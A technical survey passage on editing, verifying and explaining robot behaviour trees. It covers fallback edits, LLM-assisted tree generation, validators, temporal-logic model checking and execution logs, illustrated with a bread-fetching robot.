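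Edits don't need a tree shape to stay local. Iovino and colleagues also describe a state machine whose states all return success, failure or running, and adding a behaviour to it is as local as in a tree. However, the state machine is much harder to read, with about 36 graphical elements per skill compared with about seven for a tree.

One of their comparisons is misleading. They give every tree a cyclomatic complexity of 1, while their state machines range from 14 to 92. The 1 appears to be the essential complexity, measured after collapsing the modules, whereas the state machine figures are the plain measure. By the plain measure, even the small bread tree scores 3. Neither paper timed programmers, so the counts show how many parts an edit touches, but not how long the edit takes or how often programmers make mistakes.

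Some experience in the games industry suggests that behaviour trees can be hard to edit. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) cites a complaint by Anguelov, who writes about game AI, that developers widely misuse behaviour trees. He describes huge trees that nobody can extend without risking breaking something that already works. Biggar and colleagues suggest that one cause may be too little attention to structuring policies so that people can understand them and reuse their parts. Blackboard variables can cause the same problem, because two subtrees that share a variable can affect each other even when they are far apart in the tree.

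### Adding the fridge

Suppose the household keeps spare bread in the fridge. In the current tree, an empty pantry makes PickFromPantry! fail, and the whole tree fails with it. The robot has a skill called PickFromFridge!, so the obvious edit is to add it as one more child of the fallback:

```
Fallback
├─ HoldingBread?
├─ PickFromPantry!
└─ PickFromFridge!
```

This edit adds one node and one line. It has the same form as the safer-route edit, the smallest in the table. The edited tree also reads correctly. If the robot isn't holding bread, it tries the pantry and, if that fails, the fridge.

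Whether it works depends on how PickFromPantry! behaves. Assume that the skill drives the robot to the pantry and fails only when the robot is in front of the shelf and sees no bread. With a full battery and an empty pantry, the ticks go like this:

| Tick | Position | HoldingBread? | PickFromPantry! | PickFromFridge! | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the table | failure | running | – | towards the pantry |
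| 2 | at the pantry | failure | failure | running | towards the fridge |
| 3 | just past the pantry | failure | running | – | back to the pantry |
| 4 | at the pantry | failure | failure | running | towards the fridge |
| 5 | just past the pantry | failure | running | – | back to the pantry |

At tick 2 the robot moves a few centimetres towards the fridge. At tick 3 the fallback starts again from the left, and because the robot is no longer in front of the shelf, PickFromPantry! returns running and turns the robot back. The robot moves back and forth in front of the pantry until its battery drops below 20%, then goes to charge, comes back and repeats the cycle.

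The fallback runs PickFromFridge! only in states where PickFromPantry! fails (its failure set), and driving towards the fridge takes the robot out of those states. Swapping the two actions would only move the problem to the fridge. A different version of PickFromPantry!, such as one that kept failing for ten minutes after finding an empty shelf, would avoid the problem. Both versions have the same name, so a person reading the tree can't tell which one the robot has.

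There are several ways to repair the tree, and each has a side effect of its own:

| Repair | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Give the whole fallback memory | The robot no longer checks HoldingBread?, so it carries on to the fridge even if somebody hands it a loaf |
| Put the two pick actions in a separate fallback with memory | After a break to recharge, the robot may or may not try the pantry again |
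| Store "pantry is empty" on the blackboard and skip the pantry while it is true | Something has to clear the variable when somebody buys bread |
| Wrap PickFromPantry! in a decorator that allows one failure | The robot doesn't go back to the pantry unless something resets the decorator |
| Install a sensor in the pantry and test it first | None in the tree, but the household has to buy a sensor |

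The second repair is probably the best without new hardware. In BehaviorTree.CPP, it looks like this:

```
ReactiveFallback
├─ HoldingBread?
└─ Fallback
   ├─ PickFromPantry!
   └─ PickFromFridge!
```

*Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024) explains that a `ReactiveFallback` in this library ticks its earlier children again while a later one is running, but a plain `Fallback` doesn't. The outer `ReactiveFallback` therefore keeps checking whether the robot is holding bread, while the inner `Fallback` doesn't recheck the pantry after finding it empty.

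Nodes with memory usually reset when they return success or failure, according to *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021). If the battery runs low on the way to the fridge, the inner fallback has returned neither, so how the tree resumes after charging depends on whether the library also clears the memory of a subtree it interrupts.

The third and fourth repairs store the same information in other places. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* notes that extra conditions can always reproduce what a node with memory does, so the choice between the first three is partly a matter of taste. Only the sensor keeps the tree reactive. A visitor who had the tree and could see the pantry, the battery level and the robot could predict the robot's next action, which is the test of reactiveness that Biggar and colleagues suggest. With the other repairs, the visitor would also need to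 know whether the robot had already looked in the pantry.

### Editing with an assistant

*Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* reports an experiment in which 60 people built and edited trees in BETR-GUI, a drag-and-drop editor with an AI assistant. Most were engineering or computer science students or professional programmers, but on average they rated their familiarity with behaviour trees at 2.1 out of 5. They watched a five-minute video, practised for five minutes, and had 15 minutes for each of three simulated tasks: stacking cubes and filling a bowl, laying a table, and sorting rubbish into bins.

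Users first set the goal by choosing conditions, or by describing it in English for GPT-4 to translate. The assistant then builds a tree in stages:

1. A backward-chaining planner expands the goal into a tree. If the planner gets stuck, GPT-4 suggests preconditions that might be missing from the action descriptions.
2. Genetic programming tries changes to the tree's structure, or Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning numbers with few trials, adjusts values such as where to put an object.
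3. The interface shows the best tree so far, along with its score and whether it reaches the goal in simulation.

The user can edit a tree by hand, load the assistant's version, or send a tree back for the assistant to improve. They can also lock nodes so that the assistant can't change or remove them.

The score takes off points for objects in the wrong place, large or deep trees, failed actions and energy use. It also takes off points whenever the robot switches to an action further left in the tree than the last one. The nodes in BETR-GUI have no memory that could prevent the fridge mistake, but this penalty would lower the score for it. However, the penalty would also lower the score when the bread robot correctly interrupts its task to recharge.

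Each person used the full interface, a version without the assistant, and one of four versions with a part of the assistant missing. On the scale below, 0 is a two-node tree that fails immediately and 100 is the best score that any participant achieved. The researchers also ran the assistant by itself:

| Version | Runs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assistance | 60 | 91.1 | 9.1 |
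| No Bayesian optimisation | 15 | 90.4 | 13.9 |
| No genetic programming | 15 | 82.0 | 19.4 |
| No planner | 15 | 43.4 | 22.0 |
| No language model | 15 | 39.9 | 27.9 |
| By hand | 60 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| Assistant without human editing | 300 | 88.1 | 7.9 |

Each of the top three versions beat each of the three from "no planner" to "by hand", with no significant differences within either group. The assistant's performance therefore depended mostly on the planner and the language model, and each was of little use without the other. If either was missing, the assistant's first suggestion didn't complete any part of the task.

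Human editing raised the average from 88.1 to 91.1. The researchers conclude that people still play an important role, and the difference is statistically significant, but it is small next to the 61-point gap between full assistance and working by hand. It also leaves out part of what people contributed, because people set the goals in every version. The 300 runs without human editing reused goals that people had set with the full interface, so the experiment doesn't test how the assistant would do if it also had to work out what the user wanted.

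Users locked nodes to limit the assistant's edits in only 74 of the 120 runs that offered an assistant, even though pop-up hints encouraged it. Locking also gives limited protection, because the assistant can still add nodes around a locked one. If someone locked the battery fallback in the bread tree and the assistant added a new subtree to its left, the locked nodes would be intact but the robot would no longer check its battery first.

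Trust was another problem. Some people with the full interface refused to load a suggestion that solved the task, said they could do better, and then failed to find any solution. One participant wrote, "When AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again."

For a reviewer, accepting a bad tree is the more serious mistake, but the experiment measured how well the trees performed and didn't test whether people noticed errors in them. The tasks had no random events, so a faulty recovery branch might never run. The researchers also compared the highest score from each session, so an edit that spoiled a good tree didn't lower its author's result. The results show that novices can produce much better trees with an assistant, but they don't show whether novices can tell what an edit will do.

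### Edits that a model makes after a failure

In BETR-GUI, a person decides whether to load a suggested tree. Other systems change the tree themselves when something goes wrong. In *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, a robot has to put a blue cube on a green one, but a red cube is on top of the blue one. The grasp fails with the message "No collision free path found". The paper's system, BETR-XP-LLM, sends GPT-4 the message, a short description of the scene and a list of possible conditions. GPT-4 returns the condition that nothing is on top of the blue cube. The system inserts this as the first precondition of the grasp, and the planner adds a subtree that removes the red cube.

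The new condition also causes the planner to add a second subtree. The grasp already required an empty gripper, which had never been a problem, but the first new subtree leaves the robot holding the red cube when it reaches that check. The second subtree puts the cube down.

The system keeps the change, so it can handle the same problem next time without asking the language model. GPT-4 found the missing precondition in all ten runs of each of ten scenarios, including an upside-down cup, a locked cupboard and a closed centrifuge. But every scenario had a missing precondition. If a grasp failed because of a temporary camera fault, a model might attribute the failure to a missing precondition and add a permanent rule that the robot doesn't need.

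BETR-XP-LLM can also fill in numbers. It suggested an average grip force of 5.3 newtons for an egg and 37.2 for a hammer, and a speed of 0.1 metres per second for putting a baby in a crib. These values are sensible, but changing the speed from 0.1 to 1.0 would look trivial in a drawing of the tree, and the drawing might not show the number.

Prompts are editable too, but their effects are harder to foresee than a tree's. With a new prompt and GPT-4, BETR-XP-LLM got 97% of the hard café goals right, compared with the 65% that Chen and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5. The old prompt contained an example that treated "turn up the air conditioning" as a request for a higher temperature. GPT-4 interpreted the phrase as a request for a lower one, as most people would, and the example made it reverse every instruction about temperature. One of the improvements was to add the word "temperature",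 which made the example clear.

Other researchers use vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Ahmad, Styrud and Krueger (2024), in *Addressing Failures in Robotics using Vision-Based Language Models (VLMs) and Behavior Trees*, give GPT-4 the tree, the robot's skills and pictures of the scene before the robot starts. If a small object is blocking a hole that the robot has to put a peg into, the model adds "hole free" as a precondition. If the object is too big to grasp, the model proposes a new skill, such as pushing it away. The proposal is only a template, and a person has to complete it.

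Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025) extend this to the run itself in *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics*. The model checks each skill's preconditions before the skill starts and its effects afterwards, and it can add preconditions or propose skills. It may only use conditions already defined in the robot's software. The system detected and corrected all 16 prerecorded failures in ten runs of each, and it raised no false alarms on tasks without failures. Checking only before the robot started caught five of the 16 (31%). The rest were detected only once the robot was working, when a person would have to stop it to review the change.

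If the model decides from an image that a precondition doesn't hold, the system marks the condition as false and the planner expands the tree in response. People reading the tree should therefore know that a neural network can determine a condition's result, even though the condition looks like any other test in the drawing.

### What to check after a change

The amount a reviewer has to check again depends on the kind of edit:

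| Edit | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Replace a subtree with one that succeeds and fails in the same states and guarantees as much | The new subtree only |
| Add an alternative to a fallback | Whether the earlier alternatives keep failing while the new one runs |
| Add a precondition | Any subtrees the planner adds, and whether they undo other conditions |
| Move a subtree to the left | Everything that it can now interrupt |
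| Add a blackboard variable | Every leaf that uses it, and what clears it |
| Change a number | Every subtree that uses the number |
| Add a skill | The skill's code, and whether its description is accurate |

Fixing one fault can also reveal another. The drone policy that Biggar and colleagues use as an example originally checked the weather before the battery. If the battery was low in windy weather, the drone would climb to avoid the wind and run out of power. Moving the battery check to the front fixed that, but then the drone landed to recharge and never took off again. The researchers found both faults with an automatic checker, which they ran again after each edit.

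Comparing versions helps a reviewer find what has changed. Trees are text files, so the tools that programmers use to compare code also work on them. From the original bread tree to the repaired one, the comparison would be:

```
 <ReactiveFallback>
   <HoldingBread/>
-  <PickFromPantry/>
+  <Fallback>
+    <PickFromPantry/>
+    <PickFromFridge/>
+  </Fallback>
 </ReactiveFallback>
```

The tool can draw the trees for people who don't read XML. Ahmad and colleagues print the old and new trees side by side, with the new connections in red.

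Comparing two versions of a tree is less helpful if a language model has rewritten the whole tree, because it may have regrouped nodes without changing what they do, for instance by nesting one sequence inside another. Biggar and colleagues point out that merging all such nested pairs gives every tree a unique compressed form, so a tool could compress both versions first and show only the differences that matter. But this works only for nodes without memory. The repaired bread tree has a fallback with memory directly inside one without, and merging them would make the robot shuffle in front of the pantry again.

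A more thorough tool could compare what the two trees do in each state. It would find that the original one-line fridge edit changes the robot's behaviour only when the battery is charged, the robot has no bread and PickFromPantry! has just failed. In those states, the old tree failed, while the new one sends the robot to the fridge, as its owner intended. The edit would look correct, because the fault appears only when somebody follows the robot from one state to the next.

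## Checking a tree before it runs

Software can automatically trace a robot's states through every run that a model of the robot allows. Most systems that generate trees only validate them, which means checking the text of the tree but not what happens when it runs.

### Validation against the robot's own list

*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) describes an unusually strict validator. The robot's developers write a "contract" that lists its skills and their parameters, the permitted inner nodes and, optionally, templates for common patterns such as searching several places in turn. A coding agent fetches the contract and the names of rooms and objects from the robot, but never sees the code behind the skills. The agent writes a tree and sends it to the robot, where a program checks that the tree parses, that every inner node is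 permitted, that every leaf is a real skill and that every parameter fits. If any check fails, the agent gets a list of errors and can retry up to five times.

Salfity and colleagues gave the agent 110 tasks in simulation. A core set of 60 tested different tree structures, and another 50 varied the wording of the instructions. They ran the agent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model from Google:

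| Model | Templates | Core: valid at first attempt | Core: successful | Wording: valid at first attempt | Wording: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 100% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | 98% | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | yes | 90% | 83% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 85% | 50% | 92% | 50% |

The bottom row shows that valid trees often fail when they run. On the core set, Gemma without templates eventually produced a valid tree for 55 of the 60 tasks, but 25 of those trees failed. In 22 cases the run ended in an error, a failure or a timeout, for example because the robot tried to grasp something with its gripper already full. In the other three, the tree ran to the end without achieving the goal, which is worse because nothing signals that the task has gone wrong. This also happened in ten of the 50 tasks with varied wording.

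Most failures were in tasks that involved searching. One instruction was to search the pantry and then the fridge for bread, and put it on the table if found. This is almost the same as the fridge edit to the bread tree. Gemma failed all 12 tasks of this type without templates and completed seven with them. The template contains the right fallback, so the developer who wrote it deserves some of the credit.

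The simulated robot's contract allows sequences with or without memory, so the bread tree would pass with either kind at its root.

Salfity and colleagues also tried 14 tasks on a wheeled robot. The models produced a valid tree for every task, though a few tasks needed a second attempt. Without templates, Sonnet got full marks and Gemma lost half a mark. The templates for this robot didn't help, and Sonnet did slightly worse with them. The researchers judged success by watching the robot, and they deliberately triggered the recovery branches because an ordinary run might never reach them. When an instruction allowed three attempts to reach the lift, they blocked the robot three times to see whether it would give up and go back.

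### Requests that the robot can't carry out

The same study included ten requests that needed abilities the robot didn't have, such as speaking or counting objects, so the right response was to write no tree. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven of the ten and Gemma refused five. On the wheeled robot, both refused seven.

In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for something similar that the robot could do. When asked to call the lift, for instance, it combined driving somewhere with waiting. The validator accepts this tree because both leaves are real skills. A person reading the tree could spot the mistake, but only if they knew that the request was to call the lift.

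Another approach is to check the request before a language model writes a tree. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) does this for swarms of small robots. The system translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a safety classifier rejects the command if it is dangerous or outside the robots' job. If it passes, a language model writes a tree, and a parser rejects the tree if it is malformed or uses a node that isn't on the list of allowed nodes.

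The parser rejects many of the trees that language models write. Majeed and Majid fine-tuned Falcon3, an open model with ten billion parameters, on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees. They then tested it on 50 new commands. With no example in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the share of trees that passed the parser from zero to 72%. With two examples, the fine-tuned model reached 98%.

Majeed and Majid didn't test the classifier separately, so it is unclear how much it adds. They also scored the trees by their resemblance to a reference text, so the results don't show how many of the accepted trees would do the right thing. The classifier filters commands, so it can't catch a bad tree generated for a harmless command such as "Put bread on the table." It also receives only the translation of the command, so if the translation is wrong, every later step works from the wrong command.

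### Rules about whole runs

To search every run for a broken rule, a model checker needs a model of the tree and its surroundings, and a specification precise enough for a program to test. Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Serbinowska and colleagues define the main ones much like this:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
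|---|---|---|
| $X\,p$ | $p$ holds at the next tick | the robot is charging at the next tick |
| $G\,p$ | $p$ holds now and at every later tick | the battery is never empty |
| $F\,p$ | $p$ holds now or at some later tick | the bread gets to the table |
| $p\;U\;q$ | $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds until then | the robot holds the bread until it is on the table |

This version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes single runs, and a tree meets an LTL specification only if every possible run does. A related version, computation tree logic (CTL), can also express that something remains possible.

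*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between reaching a goal and being able to reach it, using a drone that picks a direction at random on every tick. The rule "the drone always eventually reaches its goal" is false because the drone could fly north and south forever, but "the drone can always still reach its goal" is true because a route exists from every position. A household robot could therefore satisfy the second kind of rule without ever delivering any bread.

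The model usually needs a finite number of states for the search to finish. For example, the battery level becomes a whole number from 0 to 100.

### Checking the bread tree

A small model of the bread robot needs only two variables, the battery level $b$ and the location of the loaf (pantry, gripper or table). That gives $101 \times 3 = 303$ combinations. Suppose that:

- Charge! adds one percentage point per tick, and every other tick uses one, even if the robot is idle.
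- Picking and placing can take any number of ticks, and the checker tries them all.
- The robot starts at 23% with the loaf in the pantry, and the software keeps ticking the tree after it returns success.

The most obvious rule is that the battery never runs out:

$$G(b > 0).$$

The original bread tree passes this rule because the robot charges whenever the battery drops to 19%. With a plain `Sequence` at the root, the tree fails, although validation could not distinguish it from the original. The checker finds a run in which PickFromPantry! returns running for 23 ticks and the battery falls to zero.

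Now suppose the owner also wants a low battery to be eventually followed by a charge of 80%:

$$G\big(b < 20 \rightarrow F(b \geq 80)\big).$$

In words, at every tick, if the battery is below 20%, then at that tick or a later one it is at 80% or more. The original tree fails this rule, and the checker returns a run that breaks it, known as a counterexample:

| Tick | Battery at start | Bread | Action | Battery at end |
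|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | in pantry | PickFromPantry! | 22% |
| 2 | 22% | in gripper | PlaceOnTable! | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | on table | none | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | on table | none | 19% |
| 5 | 19% | on table | Charge! | 20% |

After tick 5, the robot is back in the state it was in at the start of tick 4, so the last two rows can repeat forever, which is the chattering that the 20% condition causes. A test that only checked whether the bread arrived would have missed the chattering, because the bread is on the table by tick 3.

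The quickest repair is to change the condition from 20% to 80%. The tree then passes, because the robot charges to 80% before doing anything else and the battery never gets low. But after one tick of work the battery is at 79% and the robot has to charge again, so it alternates between working and charging for the rest of the job, which the rule allows.

A better repair gives the battery fallback memory and changes Charge! so that it reports success only at 80%:

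```
ReactiveSequence
├─ Fallback                  (with memory)
│  ├─ BatteryAtLeast20%?
│  └─ Charge!                (succeeds at 80%)
└─ ReactiveFallback
   ├─ BreadOnTable?
   └─ ...
```

Both rules now hold, and the robot can work for about 60 ticks between charges. The checker must also store, for each state, whether the fallback is partway through charging.

These results depend on the model. If the model also let somebody unplug the charger, the checker would find a run in which the charger stays unplugged forever, and the 80% rule would fail again. No change to the tree could prevent that, so the engineer would have to add the assumption that somebody always plugs the charger back in. The model also leaves out distances. If a robot needed 25% of its battery to cross the house, its tree would still pass both checks, but the robot would run flat on the way to the charger.

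### Handling larger trees

BehaVerify turns each tick into a single transition, from the state before the tick to the state after it. A checker that treated every visit to a node as a separate step would take 15 steps for two ticks of Serbinowska and colleagues' random drone, a tree of five nodes.

Each node runs at most once per tick, in an order fixed by the tree, so the tool can write each node's result as a formula instead of storing it. If an action adds 1 to a variable $x$ partway through a tick, the tool uses $x$ for the nodes before it and $x + 1$ for the nodes after it. If an action could have several outcomes, the transition branches. The number of states then depends on the variables and the choices, and adding nodes doesn't by itself increase it.

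Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two methods on trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes. The times are in seconds:

| Nodes | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

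The 2,055-node test tree is bigger than most handwritten trees, although some planners produce trees with over 3,000 nodes. It has only two variables, a counter and a true-or-false value. Trees for real robots usually have more variables and can take much longer to check, even when they are small.

### A drone that should have landed

One of those trees controls a drone that surveys an area, and has more than 30 nodes. It comes from Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*. The battery is good, low or critical. If it is critical, the drone should land at once, and if it is low, it should fly to a charging station. In simplified form, the battery branch is:

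```
Sequence                     (with memory)
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ BatteryNotCritical?
│  └─ Land!
└─ Fallback
   ├─ BatteryGood?
   └─ FlyToCharger!
```

Ingrand's tool, BT2Fiacre, translates trees into a formal language that works with existing model checkers. He used it to prove that a critically low battery leads to an attempt to land. He also proved, in a version of the model with timing, that this happens within two ticks.

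Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree, which had already been through a model checker, as closely as their tool allowed and tested a stricter rule. Whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical, the landing action must be active on the same tick. The tree fails this test because its sequence has memory. When the battery is low, the sequence reaches FlyToCharger!, which returns running, and the next tick resumes there. If the battery becomes critical on the way, the tree doesn't check it and the drone keeps flying. Using a plain `Sequence` at the root of the bread tree is the same mistake.

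The two results are consistent. Ingrand's rule applies only when a particular node, apparently the one that measures the battery, has just finished. The tree doesn't tick that node while the drone is flying to the charger, so the rule doesn't apply then. Serbinowska and colleagues say they made their discovery because faster checks let them try more rules.

Their tool took 87 seconds to confirm that the drone stays within its height limits. They then rewrote the tree to store information on the blackboard instead of in nodes with memory. This cut the reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and the check took half a second. BT2Fiacre hit the five-minute limit on both versions, but it had finished when Ingrand gave it more time. On a server with 256 GB of memory, it took 76 minutes to list the drone's 49 million states, and most checks then took under five minutes each. An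 engineer could accept that delay for a tree that will control a drone for years, but it is too long when someone is waiting to run a tree that a language model has just written.

Both tools also find a fault in a standard example, a Mars rover that unfolds its solar panels to charge and should fold them in a storm. The tree puts dealing with low power ahead of sheltering, so the rover's panels can be open during a storm. Each branch looks sensible by itself, but the fault comes from their order.

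### A neural network as a leaf

BehaVerify can also check trees in which a leaf runs a neural network. In an example from Serbinowska and colleagues, a drone flies to random goals on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the positions of the drone and the goal as four whole numbers and chooses one of four directions or no move. There are only 10,000 possible inputs, so BehaVerify runs the network on every one and stores the outputs in a table, which makes the verdict exact for that network.

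One of the two trained networks gave the right answer on all of its training data, and the other on 99.95%. The drone never hit an obstacle with either network, but only the first always got it to its goal. The checker found a run in which the second network kept choosing an action that made no progress, so the drone stopped and stayed where it was.

One wrong answer is enough to cause this. If the network outputs "no move", the drone is in the same place at the next tick, so the network gets the same input and gives the same answer, forever. In an accuracy score, this is one small error among thousands of correct answers. Reading the tree doesn't reveal the error either, because the tree is identical for both networks.

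The method works only when the network has few possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible values, so nobody could build a table for a network that uses a camera to grasp a loaf. BehaVerify has other ways to represent networks with larger inputs, but the experiments didn't test them.

### Does the robot run the tree that passed?

A proof holds only if the robot's software runs each node the same way the checker models it. BehaVerify follows py_trees, which lacks one kind of sequence with memory that BehaviorTree.CPP has, according to Serbinowska and colleagues. The word "memory" also has more than one meaning. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022), the paper on the tool's first version, reports that a node in py_trees forgets its place when any node above it returns success or failure. The textbook by Colledanchise and Ögren describes a node that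 remembers its place until it finishes.

The difference affects the repaired fridge tree. Suppose somebody hands the robot a loaf while it is going to the fridge. HoldingBread? succeeds, and so does the outer fallback. When the robot next needs bread, the inner fallback starts at the pantry under the py_trees rule, but goes straight to the fridge under the textbook rule.

One solution is to produce the running program from the same source as the model. BehaVerify can generate a py_trees program from the file it checks, and Ingrand's system can run the checked model in place of an ordinary behaviour-tree library. Neither verifies the code inside a skill, so someone has to describe what PickFromPantry! does, and the proof relies on that description just as a planner's guarantee does. BehaVerify also assumes that the surroundings change only between ticks.

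Another tool, MoVe4BT, supports nodes that truly run in parallel and rules with time limits, but its rules can't include variables such as the battery level. ArcadeBT can prove that a tree never reaches a bad state, but not that it eventually reaches a good one. Its published tests covered trees of up to 18 nodes.

*Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026) uses a language model to convert between state machines and behaviour trees. A model checker tests whether the result behaves like the original, and any differences go back to the language model for another attempt. When a tree is written from a plain instruction, there is no original policy to compare it with, so somebody has to write the rules for the check.

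### Who writes the specification

BT2Fiacre automatically tests whether each node can succeed, fail, return running or be halted, so nobody has to write those rules by hand. These tests could be useful for generated trees, since a leaf that can never succeed is probably a mistake. Engineers can also write general rules once, such as "the battery never runs out", and apply them to every new tree, whatever its task.

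Rules that come from a particular instruction are harder to formalize, because the person who gives the instruction usually can't write temporal logic. Language models are now the most common way to translate requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). They are much better at producing formulas with valid syntax than at producing formulas that match the requirement.

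In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. Their main evidence comes from *Planetarium*, a benchmark on which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. The share of correct translations ranged from only 24.8% for GPT-4o without examples to 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model. A program compared each translation with the right answer by meaning, so harmless differences in wording didn't count as errors.

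A planner could have produced a plan for about 94% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but most of those problems differed from the ones described.

These figures shouldn't be taken as current error rates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the benchmark covers three puzzle-like settings such as stacking blocks, and its planning problems are not safety rules. Two papers from 2026 do test translation into temporal logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) combines a neural translator with grammar rules and automatic repair, and *LTLGuard* (2026) gives small open models relevant examples and checks on their grammar:

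| Translation | System | Well formed | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning problems | GPT-4o, tested by Zuo and colleagues | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Temporal logic | *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Temporal logic | Mistral-Nemo 12B with *LTLGuard* | 92.8% | 67.1% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. But in all three, validity is above 90% and correctness is far lower. The café goals that GPT-3.5 wrote for Chen and colleagues had a similar but smaller gap. Newer models will have narrowed the gap.

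A wrong formula can make a bad tree look safe. Suppose a model translates the owner's request for an 80% charge as

$$F\big(b < 20 \rightarrow b \geq 80\big).$$

This formula uses the same terms as the correct rule, but it only requires the battery to be either not low or at least 80% full at one moment. The robot starts at 23%, which isn't low, so the formula is true at the first tick. The original tree passes, even though it switches between 19% and 20% forever.

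If the same language model writes both the tree and the specification, one misinterpretation can affect both. For example, a model might interpret "don't let the battery run out" as "charge the battery when the job is done", put the battery branch last, and write a rule that allows that order. The tree would then pass the check even though the battery could run out during the job. An engineer can avoid this by writing the safety rules separately.

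A failed check can also mean the rule is wrong. Serbinowska and Johnson tested a tree for an underwater robot with five warnings, including low battery, obstacle and emergency stop. They first checked whether each warning triggers its own surfacing task. This was true only for the low-battery warning. They then checked whether each warning triggers some surfacing task on the same tick, which was true for every warning except "home reached". If an obstacle and a low battery occur together, it may not matter which task brings the robot up. Someone who knows the robot has to decide which rule is right.

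Counterexamples help with that decision because people can judge them without reading temporal logic. BehaVerify draws the tree at each tick and colours each node by the status it returned. An owner who saw the battery going from 19% to 20% and back would understand the problem. But a rule that passes produces no counterexample, so the owner has nothing to inspect when a formula is too weak. One precaution is to run each new rule on a tree with a deliberate mistake. The original bread tree, which is known to stop charging at 20%, would pass the mistaken formula above, showing that the formula needs rewriting.

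## Explaining what a tree did

A robot may do something its owner didn't want even if its tree has passed every check. Suppose the household comes home to find two loaves on the table, although the bread tree should have stopped at one. If the robot kept a log, somebody can work out why it fetched the second.

### From an unwanted action back to a condition

A useful log stores the return value of every node that got a tick, in order, and every change to the variables that the nodes read. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, record both in py_trees, along with the command that each action chose. Assuming that the software keeps ticking the bread tree after it succeeds, two rows of the log might be:

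| Tick | Battery | Camera sees loaf on table | BatteryAtLeast20%? | BreadOnTable? | HoldingBread? | PickFromPantry! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,210 | 64% | yes | success | success | – | – |
| 5,211 | 64% | no | success | failure | failure | running |

The investigator starts at PickFromPantry! and works leftwards and upwards through the tree. The parent of PickFromPantry! is a fallback, so PickFromPantry! got the tick because HoldingBread?, the child to its left, had failed. That fallback is the first child of a sequence, which got the tick because BreadOnTable? had failed. BreadOnTable? got the tick because the battery check had succeeded. Of these three results, only the one from BreadOnTable? had changed since the previous tick, and the log shows that the camera had just stopped detecting the loaf.

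The log can't show whether somebody had taken the loaf away or put a cereal box in front of it, but two loaves on the table suggest that the box was hiding it. The tree responded correctly to a wrong input, so the condition or the camera needs fixing. If the log held only return values, the investigator couldn't tell whether the camera had missed the loaf or the condition's code had a bug.

Missing log entries are also evidence. If the root were a plain `Sequence` and the robot ran out of power in the hallway, the log would have no entry for `BatteryAtLeast20%?` after the first tick, which would show that the tree had stopped checking the battery. The investigator also needs the exact tree that ran. BTGenBot-2 and LLM-BT both change trees during a run, so their logs would have to include every version.

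Engineers can also investigate a neural network policy. If they saved its inputs and weights, they can usually reproduce the action, then change the inputs one at a time to see which matter. They might find that hiding the loaf from the camera makes the robot go to the pantry. But the network has no step called BreadOnTable?, so it is much harder to tell whether the error was in recognising the loaf or in deciding what to do. Some researchers train a simpler model to imitate the network and explain that model instead, as in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023).

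### Answering questions from the tree's structure

Most owners won't want to read a log. *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) describes algorithms that answer questions using the names of nodes and their positions in the tree. The main example is a robot that collects gearbox parts and inserts a large gear into a chuck, the clamp on a machine tool.

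| Question | Where the answer comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | the running node | "I move to see chuck" |
| Why are you doing this? | the nearest node above it with a different name | "in order to go insert large gear" |
| What is your subgoal? | the subtree that contains the running node | insert the large gear |
| What is your goal? | the root | build a gearbox kit |
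| How do you achieve your subgoal? | the named steps below it | move to the chuck, detect it, insert the gear |

The algorithms skip decorators, which would only clutter the answers. Their grammar is rough, but the content of the answers comes directly from the tree, so they can be no more informative than the names of its nodes. In a second example, the explanation for one of a simulated taxi's actions is "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger."

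To answer "What went wrong?", the algorithm climbs from the running node until it finds either a fallback whose first child has failed or a node that is retrying its child. It then looks below that node for the leaf that failed. One answer is "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed."

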